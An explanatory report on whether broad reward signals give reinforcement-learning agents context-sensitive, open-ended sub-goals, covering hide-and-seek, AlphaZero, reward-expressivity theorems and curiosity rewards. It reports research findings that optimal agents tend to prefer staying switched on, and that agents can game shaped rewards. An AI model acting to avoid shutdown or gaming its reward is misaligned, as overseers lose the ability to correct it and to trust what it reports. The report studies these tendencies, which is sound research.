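# Can a general reward signal give narrowly trained agents open-ended, context-sensitive behaviour?

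## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number, called a reward, and training adjusts the program to increase its total reward over time. In games, the reward is often just plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. Programs trained this way regularly do things that help them win but that nobody specified or directly rewarded, and researchers disagree about what this implies.

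A clear case is the simulated game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), which two teams play in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Hiders receive +1 at each step while their whole team is out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them; seekers receive the reverse. After about 100 million rounds, the seekers had learned to move a ramp up to the hiders' shelter and jump in. Some 10 million rounds later, the hiders had learned to counter this by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. The reward has no term for ramps, and hiders do much of their moving and locking in a preparation phase, when the seekers cannot move and every agent's reward is zero.

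Locking the ramp looks like a sub-goal, an intermediate state an agent brings about on the way to reward. The question is whether a broadly defined objective is enough for an agent to form sensible sub-goals in many situations, including ones that its training game never contained. Much of the disagreement is about what the terms in this question mean.

### Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines the agent narrowly, so the environment includes all other agents and even the agent's own body, if it has one. At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. For example, a hider in hide-and-seek observes the positions and speeds of whatever is in a 135-degree cone in front of it, along with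 readings from 30 range sensors, and it can move, grab an object or lock one in place. The agent picks its actions using a rule called the policy, which here is a neural network, a large adjustable function from observations to actions.

After each action the environment also returns a reward, a single number. Training tries to increase the return G, the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less:

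G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that locking a ramp leads to the rewards 0, 0, 1, 1 and leaving it alone leads to 0, 0, −1, −1. With γ = 0.9, locking gives

G = 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 1 ≈ 1.54

and leaving it gives −1.54. The two courses pay the same at first, and locking is still far better. In principle that is all it takes for an unpaid step to be worth learning.

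Two agents with the same fully general reward but different discount factors (γ) could differ in whether early preparation is worth anything to them. Preparation fills the first 96 of a round's 240 steps, so at the opening step, the first reward that can be nonzero has a weight of γ⁹⁶. That weight is about 0.38 if γ is 0.99 and about 0.00004 if γ is 0.9.

Agents cannot see future rewards, so many methods have them learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. Baker and colleagues trained one network as the policy and a second to predict the discounted return. Once the second network gives higher estimates for arenas with the ramps locked away, training can strengthen the actions that led there, well before any seeker moves. This explanation assumes only that the estimate rises, not that the agent has an internal idea of "ramp out of reach".

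### From narrow rewards to general ones

Rewards differ in how much of the behaviour they prescribe. At the narrow end, designers reward every step they want. Silver and colleagues accept that a reward chosen for the purpose can in principle induce any behaviour, but their own claim is much stronger. Even the weaker claim has limits. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) restate a 2021 theorem that in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some way of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward based only on the latest state can reproduce.

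A shaped reward keeps the real objective and adds extra reward for intermediate steps that designers think are useful. The agent may learn to collect the extra reward without pursuing the objective. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball, and might learn to repeatedly touch and release it instead of trying to win.

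One repair is to give each situation s a score Φ(s) for how promising it looks, and to add reward only for changes in the score, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next situation. Let Φ be 1 when the agent touches the ball and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Each touch then adds a reward of 0.9, and each release brings a penalty of 1. Because the release comes a step later, its penalty is discounted to 0.9, and the loop's total is zero. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that rewards of this form leave the best policies unchanged, and that essentially no other form guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment. Added rewards of other forms can create a new aim, and then an agent running after the ball is poor evidence that it worked out for itself why the ball matters.

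Another kind of reward depends only on whether the agent wins or loses. AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go, received 0 until the final move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Such a reward lets the agent find its own strategy but gives it little guidance early in training. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) describes a battle in the video game StarCraft in which the trained troops gain a clear advantage in numbers and then lose to a single remaining enemy. Their win rate was 0%, the same as for troops with no skill, yet more training on that battle raised it to about 80%. Many multi-agent games therefore add rewards for things like eliminating opponents, which does not always lead to a win.

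The reward in hide-and-seek is close to a bare win or loss, but agents receive it at every step after the preparation phase, so they get far more feedback than AlphaZero did. They also receive a penalty of −10 for straying too far outside the play area, which prescribes a little of their behaviour but has nothing to do with tools.

Rewards such as survival or battery life are more general still, because they don't depend on a particular game. Intrinsic rewards are the most general. They are tied to no task and come from the agent's own predictions, learning or control. One version rewards the agent for reaching situations that it predicted badly. "General-purpose reward" here covers everything from the bare win or loss to intrinsic rewards, because none of these rewards singles out an intermediate step.

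An agent can be trained narrowly even when its reward is general. A reward of plus one for winning would work for any two-player game, and the method behind AlphaZero also worked for chess and shogi, where it produced skills specific to those games. But the training data for a Go network contains only Go positions. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the environments in their examples of successful agents are far narrower than those animals face. The dispute is about agents trained this way, with a reward that could apply almost anywhere and an environment that contains very little.

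### Three strengths of the claim

Someone who says that the hiders are trying to put the ramps out of reach could mean any of these:

1. Observers can describe the behaviour that way, and the description helps them to predict it.
2. Something inside the agent represents the intermediate state.
3. That representation causes the agent's actions, so that changing it changes what the agent does.

All later discussion of sub-goals uses these three levels. The hide-and-seek results belong on the first level. Baker and colleagues write that the agents "intentionally change their environment to suit their needs", but they measured how far boxes and ramps moved and how many ended up locked. Those measurements establish a striking regularity in behaviour, and "intentionally" seems to go beyond that.

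In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point to two difficulties with judging an agent's aims from its behaviour alone. An agent may fail at something because it lacks the ability, which tells an observer little about its aims. An agent with a different aim may also act just as expected, if the same actions serve that aim too.

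The usual instrument for the second level is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact out of a network's internal activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs). In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied probes to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent is model-free, meaning that nobody gave it or explicitly taught it a model that predicts its environment. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. They did far better than comparison probes that received only the raw board. Without this comparison, researchers could credit the agent with a prediction that the probe had computed itself.

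A probe that predicts well does not establish a claim at the third level. In *Use and usability*, a review of how several disciplines think about representation, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note that an internal state can hold goal-relevant information in an easily readable format and still play no part in behaviour. This happened in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), where most of the probes predicted well but few had much effect on the agent's actions when the researchers used them to alter the network's hidden state. The probe for the directions of boxes had a strong effect, and the one for the agent's own direction of travel had a mild one. Deliberately altering a state in this way is called an intervention, and interventions are the main evidence that can move a claim from the second level to the third.

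### Context-sensitive and open-ended behaviour

An agent's behaviour is context-sensitive if its intermediate aims change appropriately when the situation changes but the reward stays the same. A hider that locks ramps every time might be following a fixed routine. If it left them unlocked in an arena where no ramp could reach the shelter, its behaviour would be context-sensitive.

Psychologists have long used a related test on animals. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat learns where to find water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, researchers take this as evidence of a goal, and if it keeps going, they call the behaviour a habit. On Abel and Ho's account, a goal differs from a habit because it combines with new knowledge about the world. The test measures only behaviour, though, so researchers have to infer that the rat represents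 a goal internally.

Arghal and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which received small mazes as text and had to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. Some of those pickups may be accidents, because walking over the key collects it automatically, but 75% of the model's wrong moves went towards the key. So the model mostly adapted, but it kept some tendency to move towards an object that usually matters in games. The locked-door maze alone would not have revealed this tendency, because the model needed the key there.

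Open-ended behaviour is a different property. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it relative to an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of things, which they call artifacts, and tries to predict the next ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T after studying everything up to time t, and E for an average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

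- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something harder to predict is always on the way.
- Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. More study of the past always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random static stops providing novelty once the observer has learned the statistics of the static. Repeatedly switching it to arbitrary new kinds of static restores novelty, but the sequence isn't learnable because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Open-endedness also depends on the observer. A stream of new aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student but meaningless to a mouse.

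The definition applies to a sequence, which for a game-playing system Hughes and colleagues take to be the series of policies that training produces. A finished agent with a fixed policy could therefore adapt well to its circumstances without being open-ended in this sense. Open-endedness also does not require breadth. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that beat people who had studied its earlier ones, although it played only Go. Open-endedness can also be temporary. AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, showed little that was new after about a month of training.

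Some researchers use "open-ended" more loosely. Pantè and colleagues apply it to training with no predefined final objective, where the agent must adapt to whatever a domain contains. That meaning is closer to context-sensitivity. This report uses the narrower definition from Hughes and colleagues.

### Four views

Silver and colleagues hold that maximising one simple reward is enough to produce the full range of useful sub-goals, as long as the world is rich enough to require them. Other researchers think that a task reward gives an agent too little reason to explore, and would add general drives such as curiosity or a preference for being in control. Others attribute the behaviour mostly to the training world, with its improving rivals and changing tasks. Baker and colleagues, for example, explain the hiders' ramp-locking by competition. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness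 is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is an objective fact to explain, because they argue that any measure of goal-directedness reflects how well an observer's formal model fits the system.

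## The view that one simple reward is enough in a rich world

Animals perceive, remember, plan, communicate and imitate, and researchers have usually explained each ability with its own goal. They treat perception, for example, as labelling objects correctly, and social intelligence as finding a stable solution to a game. Silver and colleagues propose that a single objective, getting as much reward as possible, could be enough to produce most or all of these abilities. They reason that the natural world is so complicated that an animal needs many abilities to do well at almost anything in it.

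Silver and colleagues' main example is a squirrel rewarded only for reducing its hunger. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to store them, remember the places and bluff rivals who might steal them. It even has to postpone a meal whenever it stores a nut. A squirrel that maximised its survival time or reproductive success, or minimised its pain, would need much the same skills. They therefore suggest that the choice of reward may not matter very much.

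"Reward is enough" considers a deliberately odd reward, +1 for each round pebble an agent collects. To do this really well, an agent might have to find pebble beaches, understand how tides move pebbles, use vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, persuade people to help and perhaps build a corporation. An artificial agent that maximised only its battery life or survival might similarly need as wide a variety of sub-goals as an animal that forages, fights and flees.

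All the variety in these examples comes from the world. A pebble collector in a bare room with ten pebbles could get a perfect score with very few skills. The hypothesis therefore gives little reason to expect much from an agent that has only trained in a narrow game. Silver and colleagues also think of generalisation as something that happens within a single long life in one complex environment, whereas many researchers study whether an agent can carry a skill from one environment to another. A fruit-eating animal may meet a new tree every day, get injured or live through a drought, and it copes by drawing on what it experienced earlier in its life. An agent that has only played Go has no such variety of experience to draw on.

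Silver and colleagues argue that one simple reward is enough, but they accept that some environments also require inborn knowledge, which evolution supplies in animals and designers supply in machines. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Silver and colleagues expect learned knowledge to matter more as lives get longer and environments richer, because no designer could anticipate everything that might happen.

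### Two neighbouring claims

People often confuse this hypothesis with an older one by Richard Sutton, one of its four authors. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. It concerns which goals rewards can express. Someone could reject it because they know of a goal that no reward captures, and still think that hunger is enough to make a squirrel store nuts. Silver and colleagues distinguish the two hypotheses in a footnote.

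"Reward is Enough" also makes a separate conjecture about learning. Its main hypothesis describes what a good reward maximiser would do, whatever is inside it, and the paper allows that building one may take algorithms nobody has discovered yet. The conjecture is that powerful agents learning by trial and error will in practice become generally intelligent if their environments are complex enough. The paper offers no guarantee of sample efficiency (how little experience an agent needs to learn something) and accepts that learning will fail in some specially constructed environments. This leaves a large gap in the argument, because a skill can be well worth having and still take far too long to find by trial and error.

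### How an unpaid step becomes attractive

A small example shows how a reward can make an agent value something that earns nothing by itself. Picture a line of four squares, numbered 0 to 3. The key is at 0, the agent starts at 2, and there is a locked door at 3. The agent moves one square at a time and picks up the key by stepping on it. Only passing through the door pays, and it pays 1. With γ = 0.9, the best possible play gives these values:

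| Situation (door locked) | Moves left, including the one that pays | Value |
|---|---|---|
| At 2, no key (the start) | 5 | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 |
| At 1, no key | 4 | 0.9³ = 0.729 |
| At 0, holding the key | 3 | 0.9² = 0.81 |
| At 1, holding the key | 2 | 0.9 |
| At 2, holding the key | 1 | 1 |

The values rise with every move along the route, including the first two, which take the agent away from the door. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring situation with the highest value will therefore fetch the key.

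The agent doesn't know these values at first and has to learn them. One common method is bootstrapping, in which the agent corrects one estimate by using another. After moving from situation s to s′ and receiving reward r, it replaces its old estimate with a new one:

V(s) ← r + γV(s′)

Suppose all the estimates start at zero and the agent eventually wanders to the key and back through the door. This first success changes only the last estimate, for standing at 2 with the key, which becomes 1. On the next successful trip, the estimate for being at 1 with the key becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the third, the estimate for being at 0 with the key becomes 0.81. After five successful trips, the value has spread back to the start. Real systems usually move each estimate only part of the way, so they need more trips. Silver and colleagues discuss whether a reward signal is too thin to learn from,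 and one of their answers is that the learned estimates themselves become a much richer signal that guides further learning.

If the door is unlocked, the agent can pass through in one move, so the start is worth 1. Fetching the key first would still be worth only 0.656. The reward is the same, but the best first move is now to the right, and the key is no longer worth a detour. This is a small example of context-sensitive behaviour that needs no explicit rule about when keys matter.

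The example assumes that the agent can tell whether the door is locked and has learned good estimates for both cases. If every door in training was locked, the reward does not guarantee that the agent will ignore the key when it first meets an unlocked one.

The agent also has to succeed once by luck before there is any value to spread. This happens quickly on four squares, but in a corridor 100 squares long, an agent moving at random needs about 10,000 moves on average to get from one end to the other, and about as many to come back. Adding more objects and possible actions makes a lucky success even rarer. The lack of a guarantee about sample efficiency matters most when lucky successes are rare.

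### AlphaZero

Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, whose only objective was to win. Earlier researchers had divided Go into parts such as openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective, and had great difficulty combining the parts.

AlphaZero learns by playing only against itself, and its moves are random at first. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses these outputs to guide a search through possible continuations, which usually finds a better move than the network would have produced alone. After the game, training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves rated best by the search, and its estimate towards the actual result. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

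Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported in *Science* that the program overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

One of the Go skills that Silver and colleagues list is playing safe when ahead, which follows from the reward. The program gets +1 for any win, whether by half a point or by thirty, and −1 for any loss. Suppose a program that is ahead can choose between an ambitious move that wins by a lot 90% of the time and a quiet move that wins narrowly 95% of the time. The ambitious move has an expected reward of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.8, and the quiet one has 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so it should play the quiet move. If the program is behind, and quiet play wins 5% of the time while a wild attack wins 10%, the expected rewards are −0.9 and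 −0.8, so it should attack. The same reward therefore leads the program to avoid complications when it is ahead and seek them when it is behind.

The program also discovered new opening sequences and learned to balance influence against territory, which earlier researchers had not formalised well. In chess, it learned to account for piece mobility and king safety. Silver and colleagues also give examples from outside board games. Agents rewarded for their score in Atari video games learned aspects of navigation and object recognition, and robots rewarded only for successful grips learned to separate an object from its neighbours and to adjust their grip.

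AlphaZero is good evidence that a reward based only on winning or losing can lead to a large set of useful intermediate steps in one environment, but it is less clear how much of this is due to the reward. Its designers gave it the rules and a search procedure, so it could examine the consequences of moves before making them. A squirrel gathering nuts can't do this. Self-play also gave AlphaZero an opponent of about its own strength at every stage. Neither point contradicts the hypothesis, which allows any kind of agent and counts opponents as part of the environment, but together they mean that AlphaZero can't show what a reward does by itself.

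The skills on the list also come from descriptions by human experts who studied the games, so they belong on the first of the three levels. Researchers have found ways to make strong Go programs fail badly, so such skills may not carry over to unusual positions in the same game.

### Why many rewards favour the same steps

The claim that very different rewards lead to similar sub-goals has some mathematical support. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in many environments, most rewards make it best to keep options open.

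In a simplified case, an agent can go left to A, where it will stay forever, or right to a junction, from which it can go on to B or C and stay there. Each of the three places gives a different reward per step. If the agent is patient (γ close to 1), the short delay at the junction hardly matters, and it should go to the place with the highest reward. Of the six possible rankings of the three places, two put A first and four put B or C first. Going right is therefore best for two thirds of the rankings, even though the agent has no built-in preference for junctions.

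The theorem generalises this kind of counting to any reward and every version of it made by shuffling which situations get which rewards. If one course of action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of every option the other offers, plus others, then it is optimal for at least half of those versions. For example, an agent that has been switched off can reach only one outcome, while an agent that stays on can reach many, so staying on is optimal for most rewards, and survival is a sensible sub-goal for agents with very different goals.

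This fits well with the idea that a squirrel would behave similarly under several rewards, but the result covers only optimal policies. It does not show that training will find such a policy, and trained agents are rarely optimal in any complicated environment. It also gives equal weight to every shuffled version of a reward, although designers don't choose among them at random. The sub-goal it predicts is very general, so the theorem could explain why an agent avoids a dead end but not why a hider locks a ramp. Turner and colleagues derive the preference for options from ordinary rewards, whereas some other researchers would reward the agent directly for control over its future, which they call empowerment.

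### Whether anything could count against the hypothesis

Herbert Roitblat, a data scientist, complained in *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is too vague to mean much and that Silver and his co-authors had given no specific evidence for it. They point out that animals have solved various problems and conclude that reward was enough, but one could say the same of any solution. Roitblat compared this to B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain human language through reinforcement. Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) also finds a large overlap between the hypothesis and radical behaviourism, and traces the idea to the economists' picture of people as maximisers of gain.

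The comparison with behaviourism is only partly fair. Silver and colleagues point out that a reinforcement learning agent can build and use internal states, such as memories and predictions, which is more than Skinner's theory allowed. They also think reward explains why an animal distinguishes crocodiles from logs, which an account of perception as correct labelling leaves out.

The worry about circularity is harder to answer. If maximising reward in some world takes a certain ability, then by definition anything that maximises reward there has that ability. The substantive claim is that rich worlds make most rewards demanding, and bacteria are an awkward case for it. They live in the same natural world as people and reproduce extremely well without planning or language. A defender could reply that this framework counts a body as part of the environment, so bacteria face a different and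 simpler problem, or that bacteria are poor maximisers and a better one would do more. Both replies are reasonable, but someone who can always use one or the other will never have to give up the hypothesis.

Some parts of the view can be tested, though. Researchers could train similar agents in the same rich environment, each with a different, unrelated reward, such as pebbles, battery life or survival, and check whether the same abilities appear. If the abilities depended heavily on the reward, that would weaken the claim about robustness. The conjecture about learning is also testable, at least in the sense that it would become less plausible if strong agents repeatedly failed in complex environments.

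### Whether one number can hold several aims

Other critics object to the assumption that a reward is a single number, or scalar. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that animals and useful machines have to balance conflicting aims. An animal has to respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours or days, and which matters more depends on its condition. Silver and colleagues had already answered this kind of objection briefly by saying that a single reward can be a weighted combination of several objectives.

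Weighted sums can handle many trade-offs, but not all. Suppose that a delivery robot can take one of three routes:

| Route | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 |
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If speed has a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w, the fast route scores w, the safe route scores 1 − w, and the middle route scores 0.4 whatever the weights are. Either the fast or the safe route always scores at least 0.5, so no choice of weights makes the middle route best. A sensible owner might well still want the middle route, because it is the only one that doesn't give up one aim completely. Tossing a coin between the fast and safe routes would average 0.5 on both measures, higher than the middle route's 0.4, but each trip would still sacrifice either speed or safety.

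*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the problem is general. When a rule ranks policies by several rewards at once, one ordinary reward can produce the same ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of those rewards. Apart from a few degenerate cases, this excludes rules such as "put safety strictly first" and "make the worst-served aim as good as possible".

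Skalse and Abate's standard is strict because the single reward has to rank every policy correctly, including the mediocre ones. If designers only want one particular policy to rank first, and that policy always takes the same action in the same situation, there is always a reward that ranks it first. Skalse and Abate prefer the strict standard because training in complicated environments seldom finds the best policy, so it matters how the reward ranks the others. That seems right for designers with definite preferences, but the ranking matters less for the squirrel, where the question is which abilities a given reward would bring out.

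Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single reward can produce knowledge, imitation and some use of language, but they doubt that it can produce more sophisticated social uses of language, such as persuading somebody without losing their trust. They also expect an agent trained only on one combined reward to adapt slowly if its goals change, because it has learned nothing about the reward's separate components. An agent that tracked speed and safety separately could adjust much faster if its owner began to care more about safety.

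Vamplew and colleagues' account of evolution seems to support the view that one reward is enough. They describe evolution as optimising for one thing, reproductive fitness, and producing animals with many separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and social bonding. If so, one objective was enough to produce animals that pursue several. Silver and colleagues also allow for this, noting that an agent's internal reward may differ from the goal it serves. The remaining disagreement is largely about design. Vamplew and colleagues think that building a general intelligence around a single reward would be undesirable even if it worked, because of the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

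### Tasks that no ordinary reward can express

Most of these arguments use Markov rewards, which depend only on what is happening now. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved the theorem mentioned earlier, that no Markov reward can reproduce certain ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable. They found the same limit for some rankings of policies and some rankings of sequences of events.

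One of the counterexamples has the same structure as a simple rule of the road. A driver covers two stretches of road and may keep left on both or right on both, but must not change sides. If a Markov reward makes both permitted policies optimal, left and right must be equally good on each stretch. Starting on the left and switching to the right is then optimal too, although the rule forbids it. The reward can't rule this out because it doesn't depend on which side the driver used before. Adding the earlier choice to the description of the current situation solves the problem.

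Their other main type of counterexample, a preference about what the agent would do in a situation it never reaches, is less worrying. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues reply that two policies with identical consequences should count as equally good, so they don't accept such a preference as a real goal.

Bowling and colleagues then work out exactly when a Markov reward is enough. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between lotteries over histories, and show that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

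- Completeness: any two options are comparable, even if the verdict is that they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor γ(t).

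The first four are standard axioms of decision theory and guarantee that some function u measures how good each history is. The fifth is new. In terms of u it requires

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

This lets the value of a history be written as the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. The discount factor can differ from step to step, whereas most training uses a single γ. The driver's rule violates the fifth condition because having kept left on the first stretch reverses the preference about the second, and a positive discount factor cannot reverse a preference.

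Some ordinary goals violate the other conditions. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible while using no more than 1 unit of energy per day on average. Plan A earns 5 and uses no energy. Plan B earns 8 but uses 2 units, which is over the limit, so A is better. If each plan instead has a half chance of being replaced by a day in the garage, which earns nothing and uses no energy, A's average earnings fall to 2.5 and B's fall to 4. B's average energy use falls to 1, which is within the limit, so B is now better, and this reversal violates independence. A designer could replace the limit with a penalty for each unit of energy used, but that would be a slightly different goal.

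Skalse and Abate add a type of task that depends on what an agent could have done, such as "always be able to return to the start". Ordinary rewards usually can't express these tasks either. According to the theorem about power, most rewards encourage an optimal agent to keep some options open, but usually no reward exactly expresses the requirement to keep one particular option open.

These results all concern Sutton's reward hypothesis. They show that designers can't always express what they want as a reward, which is a practical problem for anyone who hopes to direct a capable agent. They leave open whether an agent with a reward that can be expressed, such as food or battery life, would develop a wide range of sub-goals.

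### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton returned to the idea in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay about where AI should go after systems that learn mainly from human text. They want agents that act in the world over long streams of experience and learn from measurable consequences. They also briefly repeat the 2021 argument that optimising a single reward based on such consequences extremely well might be enough for broad intelligence, because even a simple goal in a complex world can require many skills. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, these agents would keep adapting over months or years and use internal simulations of the world to predict the effects of their actions.

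The rewards in this programme are more complex than a count of pebbles. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine measured signals to suit a user's request. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust the combination in response to the user's feedback. This partly answers the complaint that a single fixed reward is too rigid. It also moves some of the work from the agent to whoever or whatever chooses the signals, because an agent rewarded for sleep and steps has not worked out for itself that they matter for fitness. In a reply to the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes took up the separate dispute over whether people would want the resulting aims.

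Silver has since left Google DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company pursuing the approach. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the planned system as a "superlearner" that would discover all its knowledge through its own experience, from basic movement to major intellectual discoveries, without pre-training. This would test the 2021 conjecture much more directly than AlphaZero did, since if a system began with human text, it would be unclear how much of its ability came from that text.

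According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion and has hired several of Silver's former colleagues. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, and Kahn takes his arrival as a sign that the company will automate some of its own research. That would fit a hypothesis whose authors always accepted that the necessary algorithms might not exist yet. But the company does not seem to have published any research results. Kahn's September 2026 article covers its hires, funding and plans but mentions no results, and the company declined to comment beyond confirming the hires.

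## The view that agents need general drives such as curiosity and control

An agent has to find a reward by luck before it can learn from it. This is hard in Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game about collecting keys in a maze of deadly rooms. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that the game's rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. An agent acting at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps, and gets out of the room once every few million.

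Some researchers conclude that task rewards are too rare to learn from, and that agents also need a reward that gives feedback in every situation and isn't tied to any task. The idea comes from psychology. *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) traces it to attempts to explain why animals play with puzzles for no obvious gain, or learn actions that only switch on a light. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published the first algorithms of this kind in 1991. The roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer later built robots that seek out whatever they are learning fastest, and Daniel Polani and his co-workers developed a reward for being in control.

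Baldassarre contrasts such drives with hunger, which leads an animal to food it can use at once. The knowledge and skills an animal gains through curiosity may only become useful much later. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) argues that living things usually start with general skills that bring no reward by themselves and then combine them for particular tasks. To get the same result with task rewards, a designer would have to work out how to divide each task into learnable parts.

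In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) call evolutionary fitness the ultimate cause of behaviour. They call a drive such as curiosity the proximate cause, meaning the mechanism that evolution selected because it helps on average. The dispute with Silver and colleagues is therefore mostly about what an individual agent needs in order to learn within its lifetime.

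### Prediction error and the noisy television

The simplest kind of curiosity rewards an agent for being surprised. The agent has a model f, which takes the current observation x and action a and predicts the next observation. To make this manageable, a function φ first reduces each picture to a shorter list of numbers. The reward is the squared error of the prediction:

r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

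The model trains on whatever the agent sees, so its errors shrink in familiar places and the agent earns more by going somewhere new.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They withheld the game's score during training, and also the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent rewarded only for staying alive scores well.

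One version of the curious agent beat a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Another, which used an untrained random network for φ, did so in 70%. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When two curious players faced each other at Pong, their rallies grew long enough to break the program running the game.

Curiosity can produce sub-goals. In Breakout, for example, it can lead an agent to keep the ball in play. As the bricks disappear, the remaining pattern gets more complicated and harder to predict, whereas losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and can easily predict. The agent scores points as a by-product of keeping the ball in play.

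Beating a random agent is a weak test, though, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random ones. Burda and his co-authors also suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers place new sights along the path to success to keep players interested. That seems right to me for Mario, and it limits what the result can support, because in a world that nobody designed for players, seeking novelty might not lead to success.

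The weakness of this reward is that random events keep producing it, however long the agent has watched them. Suppose an agent predicts coin tosses, with heads coded as 1 and tails as 0. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. The agent therefore keeps getting reward from the coin, but stops getting it from a room full of useful machinery once it understands the machinery. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent settles in front of a screen of static.

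Burda and colleagues tested curiosity in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the room furthest from the start. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while agents with it usually learned to reach the reward every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still eventually reached the reward.

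### Random network distillation

The 2018 work on Montezuma's Revenge changed what the agent has to predict. A network f with random, fixed weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network f̂ learns to imitate it. The curiosity reward is the imitation error:

i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

f always gives the same output for the same picture, so there is always a correct output to learn, and the error is high mainly for pictures unlike those the agent has seen. The agent would presumably still get reward for a while from a screen that kept showing truly unfamiliar images.

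The researchers added this bonus to the game's own score and compared it with the score alone and with the older prediction-error bonus. These were the average final scores:

| Game | Score only | With prediction error | With random network | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
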